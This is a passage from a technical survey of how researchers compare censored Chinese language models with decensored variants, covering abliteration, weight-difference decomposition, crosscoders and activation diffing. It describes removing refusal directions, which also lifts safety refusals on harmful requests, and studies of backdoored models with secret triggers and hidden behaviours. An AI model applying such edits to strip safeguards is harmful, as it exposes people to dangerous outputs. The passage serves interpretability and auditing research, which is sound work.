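An answer that comes from the original's weights may still be false. In a pilot test, Ko asked an abliterated model from the American company Nvidia about 1989, and it named a hardline politician who never existed. The name was a garbled version of Zhao Ziyang, the party leader who had sympathised with the students. The error did not recur in 54 later answers from the original and abliterated versions. Any language model can make something up, and one that no longer tends to refuse has more opportunities to do so. Researchers therefore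 need to ask the same question many times before treating an answer as knowledge the original had withheld.

### Dangerous requests and political questions

The refusal direction usually comes from dangerous requests, and Ko points out that makers also validate the edit on such requests rather than on political ones. An abliterated variant therefore loses safeguards unrelated to China. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, the original Qwen 7B complied with 7.0%, while Arditi and colleagues' edited version complied with 79.2%. A change in an abliterated variant's weights may thus affect how it handles dangerous requests rather than censorship, as may a change in the weights of Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, which received extra safety training.

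Political refusals may also survive the edit if they depend on a different direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences by computing directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models. These included refusals of hate speech, professional advice, tasks the model cannot do and questions too vague to answer. They did not include political censorship.

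They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If all refusals shared one direction, the values would be close to 1. In Google's Gemma 2, the values were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles.

Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything, and the refusals differed mainly in phrasing. Removing a direction had narrower effects. Without the direction computed from safety refusals, the models stopped refusing most safety prompts but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in four categories unrelated to safety.

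A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories worked more broadly. On a pooled test, it overturned 87.1% of an older Qwen model's refusals, compared with 12.5% for the safety direction. The 12.5% is hard to reconcile with the steep fall on safety prompts, because six of the 11 categories concern safety or content policy. The exact shares probably depend a lot on the test prompts, but the mixed direction did better in all three models.

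If political refusals are partly separate in the same way, an edit based on dangerous requests should remove only some of them. Ko's copy of Qwen refused none of the questions about 1989, so a separate direction doesn't always prevent the edit from working. Some researchers avoid the uncertainty by removing a direction computed from political questions instead.

### An early test on Qwen2

In an early experiment on Chinese censorship, abliteration removed most but not all of the refusals. Leonard Lin (2024), a developer who trains Japanese-language models, describes it in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*. He asked ChatGPT and Claude for sensitive questions, tested them on a local copy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and kept about 95 that the model reliably refused in English. These covered Tiananmen Square and lesser-known protests, the Uyghurs, civil rights, and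 ways around China's internet controls.

Abliteration reduced the refusal rate from close to 100% to about 20%. The starting rate was so high because Leonard Lin had discarded the questions that Qwen2 answered. Qwen2's responses also varied between attempts. When asked three times what was happening to the Uyghurs, it gave the government's account twice and refused once. Qwen2 might therefore have answered some of the 95 questions on another try without any edit, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall of about 80 points. Lin doesn't say which requests he used to compute the refusal direction, so the remaining 20% doesn't show that dangerous requests give the wrong direction for political refusals. General performance hardly changed, with the overall score on the MixEval benchmark falling from 0.4345 to 0.4285.

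Leonard Lin reports that the abliterated model's English answers generally tended to mirror the original model's Chinese ones. When he asked the original in English about the Uyghur detention camps, it refused to answer. In Chinese, it replied that the camps were a lie spread by people with bad intentions. The abliterated model gave almost the same reply in English, calling the camps "a complete lie made up by those with ulterior motives". In these cases, the edit removed the refusal but left the state narrative in place. This is Lin's impression from reading the answers, and he gives no count of how many repeated the government's account.

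The original also refused over 80% fewer questions in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found the opposite pattern in other Chinese models, but the results don't necessarily conflict. Leonard Lin had selected questions that Qwen2 refused in English, so the refusal rate in any other language was likely to be lower.

A question about the "chained woman" drew a different kind of false answer. In 2022, a trafficked woman was found chained in a hut in rural China, which caused a scandal. Qwen2 refused to discuss the case in English, but in Chinese it instead told the story of Liu Qiao'er, who resisted an arranged marriage in the 1930s. If an abliterated model gave this answer in English, counting refusals would not reveal the problem.

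### Singular value decomposition

The difference left by retraining is harder to interpret because no formula gives it in advance. A single training step, though, changes a matrix that receives the activation a by just −η g aᵀ, where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) notes that repeated steps on one fixed input leave a change of rank one.

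Real fine-tuning adds up many such changes for different inputs, so ΔW can have a high rank. But similar examples tend to push the weights in similar directions, and their effects accumulate. If thousands of examples train a model to begin a factual answer where it used to apologise, the change they have in common should account for a large part of ΔW.

Researchers can look for these accumulated changes with singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into parts of rank one and orders them by strength:

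ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a direction, and each σ is a positive number called a singular value. The u directions are at right angles to one another, as are the v directions. When the input points along v₁, the altered matrix's output differs from the original's along u₁, in proportion to σ₁. The squares of the singular values add up to the squared size of ΔW. If the values were 3, 2 and 1, their squares would be 9, 4 and 1, so the strongest part would account for 9/14, or 64%, of the squared size, and the strongest two together for 93%.

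In the abliteration example, ΔW has only one part, with a singular value of 1.84. Its u₁ is r or −r, and its v₁ is (1.2, 1.4)/1.84, or about (0.65, 0.76). Anyone with both sets of weights can therefore recover the refusal direction from ΔW without running either model.

It is important to decompose the difference between the two versions' weights, because retraining could be almost invisible if a researcher decomposed each version separately and compared their singular values. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed the singular values of several attention matrices by at most about 0.005. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that post-training mostly multiplied the main singular values by a common factor.

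The difference between two weight matrices, ΔW, can be informative even when the matrices look alike. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) studied fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text. The singular directions of the full matrices barely changed, but most of the singular directions of ΔW matched the subject of the fine-tuning. After training on pictures of flowers, for example, the strongest directions of ΔW corresponded to concepts such as alpine flowers and camellias.

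### Testing the method on known alterations

Zhong and Raghunathan used SVD to find out what a model had learned from fine-tuning, without access to the training data. In each layer, they decomposed ΔW for the final attention matrix and the final feed-forward matrix, then kept the 20 strongest output directions u from each. They ran ordinary conversations through the altered model and recorded how closely its activations aligned with each direction. Their method flags a new input if the alignment falls outside the range recorded so far.

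Zhong and Raghunathan first applied their method to models with backdoors, which had been trained to comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appeared. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged at least 93% of conversations containing the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 66.7% of conversations containing the trigger. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. When they repeated the training with rarer words, the rate rose only to 69.7%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

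They also tested three models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" a subject. The method flagged 91.0% of conversations about Harry Potter in one model and 95.4% of those about harmful content in another, but only 36.2% of those about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in the third.

In the third model, unlearning had reduced the score on a biology test from 63.7% to 31.2%. When Zhong and Raghunathan steered the model by removing the flagged directions during use, the score recovered to 56.2%, which suggests that unlearning had hidden much of the knowledge without erasing it. The Harry Potter model, whose makers had trained it on altered facts, was more resistant to steering. Even when steered, it named R. L. Stine as the author and placed one of the creatures on an invented planet.

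A decensored variant that learned new answers may be more like the Harry Potter model. If so, removing a few directions from ΔW would not fully restore the original's account of events.

### Political directions in Qwen

Zhong and Raghunathan then compared three assistants with their base models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B, an American model with public training data. Here ΔW reflects the developer's own post-training, including, in Qwen's case, any political censorship that Alibaba added at that stage. They ran a million conversations through each model and found those that aligned most and least with each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words.

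Six summaries for Qwen contained a word beginning with "politi", such as "political", and none for Llama or OLMo did. One of the six described mostly Chinese political essays. Refusal came up in 5.4% of cases for Qwen and 5.5% for Llama.

This is weak evidence that Alibaba trained Qwen on political material. Another of the six summaries describes conversations about programming and algorithms that include a single historical political incident. Political content is also lost because summaries are limited to ten words. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations set out Chinese Communist Party ideology, but the summary did not mention politics. OLMo had no political summaries either, although between 1.7% and 3.7% of its sampled training examples were political.

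Researchers would need to steer the model along these directions to find out whether any of them influences its answers. The method also detects only behaviours that occur in the conversations researchers feed it. If nobody in those conversations asks about June 1989, the method may miss a direction that controls the answer.

### What the two kinds of variant should look like

An abliterated variant and a retrained one should leave very different weight differences.

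| Property of ΔW | Abliterated variant | Retrained variant |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices affected | Usually those that write to the activations | Any that the maker chose to train |
| Rank in each matrix | One | Up to the limit set by LoRA, or higher with full training |
| Output directions | The same r throughout, if the maker used one direction | Several, differing between matrices |
| Size | Set by how much the original wrote along r | Set by the training |
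| Source of new answers | None | The training examples or rewards |

Some makers instead edit the matrices that take the activations as input. In its simplest form, this edit is W′ = W − W r rᵀ, which removes the effect of any part of the input that lies along r. The difference again has rank one, but r is now the input direction v₁, so a researcher who examined only output directions, as Zhong and Raghunathan do, would not find it.

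A low-rank weight difference does not by itself show that a model was abliterated. In *Does reasoning exists in low rank*, Vu compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, with the small DeepSeek model it came from. The weight difference was again concentrated in relatively few directions. Vu kept only the 64 strongest components of the difference in each weight matrix and added them to the DeepSeek model. By majority vote over 32 attempts, the resulting model solved 61.3% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 59.0% for DeepScaleR and 54.7% for the DeepSeek model. Retraining a model to remove political censorship could also produce a low-rank difference, particularly if the maker used LoRA.

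The formula provides a stricter test. Once a researcher has r from one matrix, the difference in each of the others must equal −r rᵀW. Training could produce a rank-one change, but that change would be very unlikely to have exactly the right size and input direction in every matrix. Partial edits and rounding of weights would make the match inexact, so researchers would have to allow for small errors.

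Ko's byte-by-byte audit of the two Qwen files shows why this test is useful. Ko found that 144 blocks of weights had changed, all among those that write to the activations. The embedding matrix, which turns each token into its first activation, was unchanged. Arditi and colleagues edit that matrix too, so the variant's activations may still contain some of r.

The audit confirms where the edit was made, but as Ko notes, fine-tuning restricted to the same blocks would also pass it. The maker had also stored 89 of the 144 blocks at higher precision, which changes their bytes even where the edit does nothing. Decomposing the weight differences would give much better evidence of how the new values arose. The same analysis could help identify Interpretic AI's undisclosed "targeted weight edit" of Qwen3.8-27B. If the differences all had rank one and shared a direction, the edit would probably be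 a form of abliteration.

### The missing comparison of R1 and R1-1776

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of R1-1776's weights with those of R1, although both have been available since February 2025. The models are too large for most academic groups to run, but comparing weights is much less demanding because a computer can load one pair of matrices at a time.

A sensible first step would be to measure the size of ΔW relative to W in every matrix. Most of R1's layers have 256 alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. If Perplexity's training changed a few experts much more than the rest, those experts would be good candidates for a role in censorship. A similar change everywhere would suggest a broader effect on style or on the handling of Chinese, which could also explain the lower score Microsoft measured on Chinese school mathematics.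 SVD would then show whether a few directions account for most of the change.

MAI-DS-R1 offers a way to separate the political changes from the others, because it descends from the same original. For a given matrix, let u₁ to u₂₀ be the strongest output directions of one variant's ΔW, and w₁ to w₂₀ those of the other's. Their overlap is

overlap = (1/20) × Σ (uᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all 400 pairs and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The overlap is 1 if both sets span the same 20-dimensional space and 0 if every u is at right angles to every w. R1's activations have 7,168 entries, so two random sets would score about 20/7,168, or 0.003.

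A much higher score would not yet be evidence of a common censorship mechanism, because any two rounds of training on long chains of reasoning might change some of the same directions. A version of R1 retrained on an unrelated subject, such as medicine, would be a fairer baseline than chance. If R1-1776 and MAI-DS-R1 overlapped much more with each other than with the medical model, the shared directions would probably be related to political answers.

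To test that, researchers would have to run the models. They could add only the shared parts of ΔW to R1, much as Vu did with DeepScaleR, and ask it about the topics it normally censors. If R1 then answered while its tone and its Chinese mathematics score stayed the same, the shared parts would be enough to change the political answers. If its answers didn't change, the effect might depend on weaker parts of ΔW that the overlap left out, or on several layers acting together.

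## Comparing activations between models

Comparing weights can show where somebody altered a model, but not which questions the alteration affects. To find that out, researchers run both versions on the same text and compare their activations. Retraining probably changes nearly every number in an activation slightly, so it is hard to tell which changes relate to censorship.

### One dictionary for two models

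Models seem to represent many more concepts than an activation has entries, so the directions for different concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating these concepts. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. One feature might be active in text about cooking and another in apologies.

A crosscoder, which Anthropic (2024) introduced in a research note, can learn one dictionary for two models. A common version processes each token in four steps.

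1. It takes one activation from each model, usually from a middle layer.
2. It computes a score for every feature from each activation and averages the two models' scores.
3. It keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
4. It reconstructs each model's activation by multiplying the features' vectors by their scores and adding the results. Every feature has one vector for model A and another for model B.

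Training adjusts the dictionary until both reconstructions are close to the real activations. A feature always has the same score for both models, but its two vectors can differ. Researchers compare their lengths using the relative decoder norm:

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

where ‖dᴬ‖ and ‖dᴮ‖ are the lengths of the feature's vectors for A and B. If the lengths are 3 and 1, R is 0.75. A value near 0.5 means that the feature contributes about equally to both models, and a value near 1 or 0 means that it contributes almost entirely to one. Suppose A is Qwen and B is a decensored variant. A feature with R near 1 that was active on questions about June 1989 would be a good candidate for part of the censorship mechanism.

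R compares the lengths of a feature's two vectors but not their directions. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), a comparison of two models with different designs, found features with R between 0.3 and 0.7 whose vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. In a decensored pair, a feature like this might be active on the same political questions in both models but push one model towards refusing and the other towards answering. Researchers should check the vectors' cosine similarity as well as their lengths.

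### Why training favours shared features

Ordinary crosscoder training tends to miss features that belong to only one model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain that the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, so training fills it with shared features first. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 in each model it contributes to, and the training objective adds a penalty of 3 per model for using it. A feature shared by two models then has a net benefit of 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, while an exclusive one has a net benefit of 2.

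An exclusive feature has to be useful in more situations than a shared one to be worth including, so it often combines unrelated concepts. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared two small Claude models, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many had no clear interpretation.

Training can also cause the opposite error, making a shared concept appear exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces this error to the form of the penalty in the original crosscoder, which can shrink a concept's vector for one model to zero if the concept is slightly more important in the other. The paper reports that the problem was severe in a comparison of the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that most features that seemed unique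 to the chat model were present in both models at different strengths.

Newer crosscoders avoid much of this second problem by keeping a fixed number of features instead of using the penalty. They still favour shared features, because the number is limited and a shared feature can reduce the error in both models.

### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed this preference by dividing the dictionary in advance. Their "dedicated feature crosscoder" has 131,072 features, of which it reserves 5% for each model and leaves 90% shared. It reconstructs each model's activation only from that model's own features and the shared ones:

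x̂ᴬ = Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ, summed over A's features and the shared features

x̂ᴮ = Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ, summed over B's features and the shared features

Here fᵢ is the score of feature i. Training minimises

L = Σ (‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖²) + α × L_aux

where the sum runs over tokens, xᴬ and xᴮ are the real activations, and α is 0.03. The last term, L_aux, encourages training to make use of features that have been inactive for a long time. A feature reserved for A plays no part in reconstructing B, so training has no incentive to turn it into a shared one.

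On artificial data with known differences, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also mislabelled more features as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false alarm.

Researchers compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 million tokens, half from web pages and half from chats. The two models can split the same text into different tokens. For example, "1989" might be one token in one model but "198" and "9" in the other. The researchers therefore matched stretches of text and used the activation at the end of each. This step isn't normally needed to compare an original with its decensored variant, because both usually split text in the same way.

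### The "CCP alignment" feature

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short description of each feature, based on the ten passages where it was most active. It also flagged features that might be related to harmful behaviour, including censorship. Jiralerspong and Bricken selected features from this list and steered the models with them.

One of the features exclusive to Qwen was labeled "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but adding this feature made it answer with propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower features covered Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and the Chinese position on "debt trap" diplomacy. Adding one of these made Qwen give the Chinese government's account in reply to a generic prompt.

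Llama had an "American exceptionalism" feature. Adding it turned a balanced answer into a strong assertion of American superiority, but subtracting it had no notable effect. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same two models found only one broad, less exclusive version of the CCP feature.

To measure the effect, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered Qwen on 30 questions about subjects such as Xinjiang, Tibet and the origins of the coronavirus. Claude rated from 1 to 5 how closely each answer followed the Chinese government's position. Adding the feature raised the average rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, while the same test on Llama showed almost no effect. The steering strength ranged from −4 to 4, where 1 corresponds to the feature's highest score in the training text, so the strongest settings were far outside the model's normal range.

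The rating scale combines refusal with viewpoint, scoring open discussion 1, a smooth refusal 3 and obvious propaganda 5. An average of 3 could therefore mean that Qwen refused every question, or that it answered half openly and half with propaganda. However, the published examples suggest that a single direction can move an answer from open discussion to refusal to propaganda. If so, refusal and state narratives partly share a mechanism.

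In Leonard Lin's experiment with Qwen2, abliteration removed most refusals but often left the government's account in place, which is evidence against a completely shared mechanism. Researchers could check this with little compute by finding the refusal direction in Qwen3-8B and measuring its cosine similarity with the CCP feature. They could test it more directly with ablation experiments on the same model, removing a direction and recording how the answers change.

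Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested whether the features were exclusive to one model. They trained a linear map between the two models' activations, translated each feature through it and steered the other model with the result. If the two models' behaviour had nothing in common, the feature received the maximum exclusivity score of 5. All the political features scored 5, but so did a Llama feature for floating islands. Qwen can presumably represent floating islands, so a high score may only mean that the translation failed. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that exclusivity applies to the representation and does not show that the other model lacks the concept.

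A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, also revealed a CCP alignment feature in the Chinese model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the research, presents this as confirmation that the method works consistently across models. The confirmation is weaker than it appears because the two Chinese models have a common ancestor. DeepSeek made its model by training the Qwen3-8B base model on reasoning from a larger version of R1.

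GPT-OSS had a feature that controlled whether it refused to reproduce copyrighted text. When researchers subtracted this feature, the model complied with requests for the text, but its output was mostly made up. Subtracting a censorship feature from a Chinese model could similarly produce confident but false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

The CCP feature was the most stable result, appearing in all three training runs with different random seeds, while American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese features each appeared in two. Anthropic reports that the method found the CCP feature in five of five runs and American exceptionalism in four. These totals evidently include two runs that reserved only 1% and 3% of the dictionary for each model, so they are not five repetitions of the same experiment.

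Jiralerspong and Bricken concede that most exclusive features do not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They also expected to find the ideological features because earlier research had documented censorship in Chinese models. They had not anticipated the copyright feature, so it is better evidence that the method can reveal something new. They make no claim about whether the CCP feature came from deliberate training or from the text the models learned from.

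### Mirror features

A decensored variant should be easier to compare with its original than Qwen is with Llama, but crosscoders can work poorly on such closely related models. In preliminary experiments on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", matching features that the crosscoder assigns separately to each model.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Claude models. They found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to each model, and the ones they could interpret were active in similar contexts. They think this is probably because fine-tuning often changes when a model uses a concept without creating a new one. A crosscoder gives each feature a single score for both models. If two models represent a concept in the same direction but use it on different occasions, no single feature can describe both, so the crosscoder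 may learn two copies.

Decensoring could easily lead a crosscoder to produce a separate refusal feature for each model, even if both represent refusal in the same way. Suppose the original refuses questions about Tiananmen Square and requests for bomb instructions, while the variant refuses only the bomb requests. A researcher who found two refusal features might conclude that the retraining had replaced one mechanism with another, when it had only changed what triggers refusal.

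The explanation isn't certain. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry in artificial data by varying how often the two models used a concept at the same time, but another group's crosscoder on openly available models did not show the symmetry, so it may depend on the models or the training text. Researchers can look for mirror features by comparing each original-only vector with every variant-only vector, since two copies of one concept should point in nearly the same direction. They could also redesign the crosscoder so that a feature has the same direction in both models but a separate score in each.

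Another problem is that small changes contribute little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, report that earlier designs, including the dedicated version, fail to find the important features when fine-tuning was narrow. They add a term to the training objective that requires the non-shared features to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

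L_Δ = ‖(xᴮ − xᴬ) − Σ fᵢ(dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

where the sum covers only the non-shared features. If the political change is small compared with everything the models have in common, it still makes up a large part of xᴮ − xᴬ.

Kassem and colleagues also have each model answer ordinary prompts, then run both models on both sets of answers. This design would suit R1 and R1-1776 well. If each model generated its own reply to a question about 1989, their activations would soon differ because they were processing different words. When both process the same refusal and then the same factual answer, any difference in their activations comes from the models.

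In tests on ten narrowly trained models, the method found features that changed the trained behaviour when researchers steered with them. The ten included models with false beliefs and models trained to conceal a word, but no politically decensored models.

### Subtracting activations on unrelated text

A much simpler method doesn't need a dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They subtracted one activation from the other at each of the first five tokens and averaged the results for each position:

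δ = mean of (h_after − h_before)

where h is the activation at a middle layer. The text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so one might expect the average to be uninformative. In fact, it often revealed the subject of the training.

The researchers interpreted δ in two ways. First, they inserted it into a model's activations to see which words it made more likely. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these words included "culinary". Second, they added δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated requests. When they asked the cake-baking model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with δ added, it began writing about cake baking.

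The test covered 33 fine-tuned models. An AI agent received the activation results, asked each pair of models up to five questions and tried to work out the purpose of the training. It identified the general purpose for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are partly a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes even where they are irrelevant. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original's. The models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning text, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if δ represented overfitting. The third, a small Gemma model, became slightly worse at this, but it was also sensitive to replacing other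 directions.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 containing false facts weakened it considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the training's purpose. The extra text sometimes also made the model learn the false facts less well, particularly a small Llama model. Training as broad as the kind that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no detectable trace.

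For R1-1776, the result would depend on what else Perplexity included in the training. If it used only answers to the 40,000 sensitive prompts, δ might produce words about China even when measured on cooking recipes. It might also reveal patterns from the undisclosed teacher model, such as common opening phrases. Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1 on about 0.3 safety examples for every political one, a higher ratio than that of the ordinary text that weakened the traces in Minder and colleagues' experiment. But safety is also a narrow subject, so those examples may leave their own trace.

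δ should be more predictable for an abliterated variant. Wherever the original normally writes along the refusal direction r, δ should point largely along −r. Researchers can already obtain r from the weight difference, so subtracting activations would mainly serve as a check in this case.

The absence of a trace on web text would not mean that the retraining had left the censorship unchanged. A variant might differ from its original only when someone asks about a censored subject, and averaging over web text would then miss the change. Researchers could instead compute δ separately for political questions and for similar non-political ones, then subtract:

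δ_political − δ_other

If δ_political were (2.0, −1.5, 0.5) and δ_other were (1.8, 0.1, 0.5), the difference would be (0.2, −1.6, 0). The large change in the first entry almost disappears because it occurs on both kinds of question, while the change in the second remains because it is specific to political ones. This method requires researchers to know in advance which subjects to test.

### Training one model to match another

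Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, don't need to choose the subject in advance. They train one model, the anchor, on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts until its activations resemble those of the related model they want to examine, the suspect. They then run both on a much wider set of prompts and look for subjects on which the two models still differ.

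For a prompt x, training minimises

Σ ‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

summed over layers, using the activation at the prompt's last token. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour, but it never encounters the prompts that trigger the unusual behaviour. If the suspect processes those prompts in a special way, a difference should remain.

The test set has 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. Haselhorst and colleagues express each group's average difference as a number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. In one test, they trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, which did not trigger the quotations, scored about 6, so the method can identify the right subject even if the test set doesn't contain the exact trigger.

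The censorship test used the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B as the suspect and its base model as the anchor. The group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of the 518. These topics scored between 3.6 and 5.0, depending on the prompts and the measure of difference. The signal was much weaker than in models with deliberately installed backdoors, whose triggers scored between 7 and 205 on one of the two measures.

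The result for DeepSeek was weaker still. In an early 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the Chinese topics scored 1.8 on one measure and 0.9 on the other. Haselhorst and colleagues treat scores above about 1.6 as unusually high, so only the first score qualifies. No relevant group reached the top ten on either measure. This model is much older and smaller than R1, so the result is weak evidence about how R1 censors.

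Haselhorst and colleagues ran the same procedure on the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. The Chinese topics scored below the average for harmless prompts in that comparison, so the Qwen result is not a general effect of turning a base model into an assistant. In one appendix they express high confidence that Alibaba's censorship was deliberate, but elsewhere they accept that the comparison cannot distinguish deliberate censorship from other effects of post-training. The more cautious interpretation is right, because a difference in activations on Chinese politics might reflect caution, factual detail or a slanted account, and the score does not show which.

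The method could be more useful for comparing an original with a retrained variant. If researchers trained R1-1776 to match R1 on harmless text in several languages, the training should remove many differences in style and in how the two models handle Chinese. Any remaining difference on questions about Tibet would then be more likely to reflect censorship. The researchers would have to keep Chinese politics out of the training text, or R1-1776 might learn to imitate R1 on those subjects too.

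Arete-27B would be a good subject. If it still differed from Qwen on free markets or environmental policy after matching, that would be evidence of a broader change in viewpoint, which researchers would miss if they tested only censored topics.

The method may fail on abliterated variants. The original model writes along the refusal direction to some extent even on harmless text, so training the variant to match it could undo the abliteration and thereby remove the difference on political questions. Researchers could detect this by checking whether the matched variant has started refusing again.

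Haselhorst and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Unlike R1, none of these was a reasoning model or a mixture-of-experts model. They also examined activations only at the last token of the prompt, but some of R1's censorship may take effect later, while it writes out its reasoning.

### A placebo for decensoring

As with weight differences, some of the activation changes between R1 and R1-1776 may come from retraining in general. To help separate these from the political changes, researchers could train another copy of the original as a placebo. They would train it for equally long on non-political data, with the same teacher, languages, answer lengths and training settings. For example, if Inkling wrote a variant's training answers about Chinese politics, it would also write the placebo's training answers about gardening.

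Let O, V and P be the average activations of the original, the variant and the placebo on the same political questions. The change specific to the political training is

(V − O) − (P − O) = V − P

The original model cancels out of the calculation, but researchers still need it as a baseline for the placebo's behavior. Further training of any kind might weaken refusals. If the placebo also began to answer questions about June 1989 that the original refuses, some of the decensoring would be a side effect of retraining.

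The same comparison would help with crosscoders. Suppose 40 features seem present in the original but absent from the variant, and 35 of them are also absent from the placebo. Only the other five are good candidates for a role in censorship. Steering the original with those five could show whether any of them affects its political answers.

A gardening placebo would not rule out every alternative explanation, because political questions are more controversial than gardening questions and a teacher's opinions are more likely to affect the answers to them. Additional placebos can test other explanations.

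| Comparison model | What it has in common with the decensored variant | Explanation it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on non-political answers | Teacher, length and training settings | General effects of retraining or the teacher's style |
| Trained on another country's politics | The same, plus controversial subjects | A general change in how the model handles politics |
| Retrained on the same political examples in a different order | Everything except chance variation | A difference that appears in only one run |
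| Edited to remove an unrelated direction | The form of an abliteration edit | General damage from removing any direction |

The direction for the last comparison needs to be chosen carefully. The model may barely use a random direction, so removing it would have little effect and make abliteration seem more specific than it is. Minder and colleagues faced the same problem when testing whether δ mattered. They used the difference between the original model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens, which is more likely to be a direction the model uses. An abliteration placebo could remove a direction chosen this way, with the edit scaled to the same size as the real one.

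Only the political examples contain the teacher's claims about Xinjiang, so a placebo cannot show whether a variant's new account of events came from its teacher or was already in the original model. To find out, researchers would still need to vary the teacher or ask about events missing from the training examples.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of activations in R1 and R1-1776. Outsiders could not build an exact placebo for R1-1776, because Perplexity has not disclosed the teacher or training settings it used. The nearest published control is Haselhorst and colleagues' test on Llama 2, but Llama 2 differs from Qwen in developer and training text as well as post-training.

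A small model would be a more realistic place to start. For the 8-billion-parameter models, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed three high-end GPUs for about a day to collect activations, and one for another day to train each crosscoder. A 2-billion-parameter model should need less computation. Researchers who decensored one themselves could use identical settings for the political and placebo runs and repeat each several times. The Bubba adapter was trained on 492 answer pairs, which suggests that the political training set would not have to be large.

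## How the models represent political refusals and state narratives

Comparing a decensored variant with its original is easier if researchers know how the original produces censored answers. One direction might control both refusals and state narratives, in which case a single edit could stop both. If separate directions control them, a variant could answer every question and still repeat the government's account. Several researchers have looked for these directions by steering the originals.

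### A direction for refusal

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, computed a refusal direction for each of eight open-weight chat models, including three Qwen models. They first scored every prompt for how likely the model was to refuse it:

refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) f(s)

Here s is a possible opening of the answer to prompt x, and p(s | x) is its probability. The function f is 1 if the opening contains refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", −1 if it shows the model complying, and 0 if it is unclear. If a model opens with a refusal 70% of the time, complies 20% and is unclear 10%, the prompt scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

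They then averaged the activations of refused prompts, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and subtracted a similar average for answered prompts. They measured both averages from a neutral point, the mean activation of borderline prompts. To steer, they moved each activation to the neutral position along the direction v, then pushed it a chosen distance either way:

h′ = h − (component of h along v) + λv*

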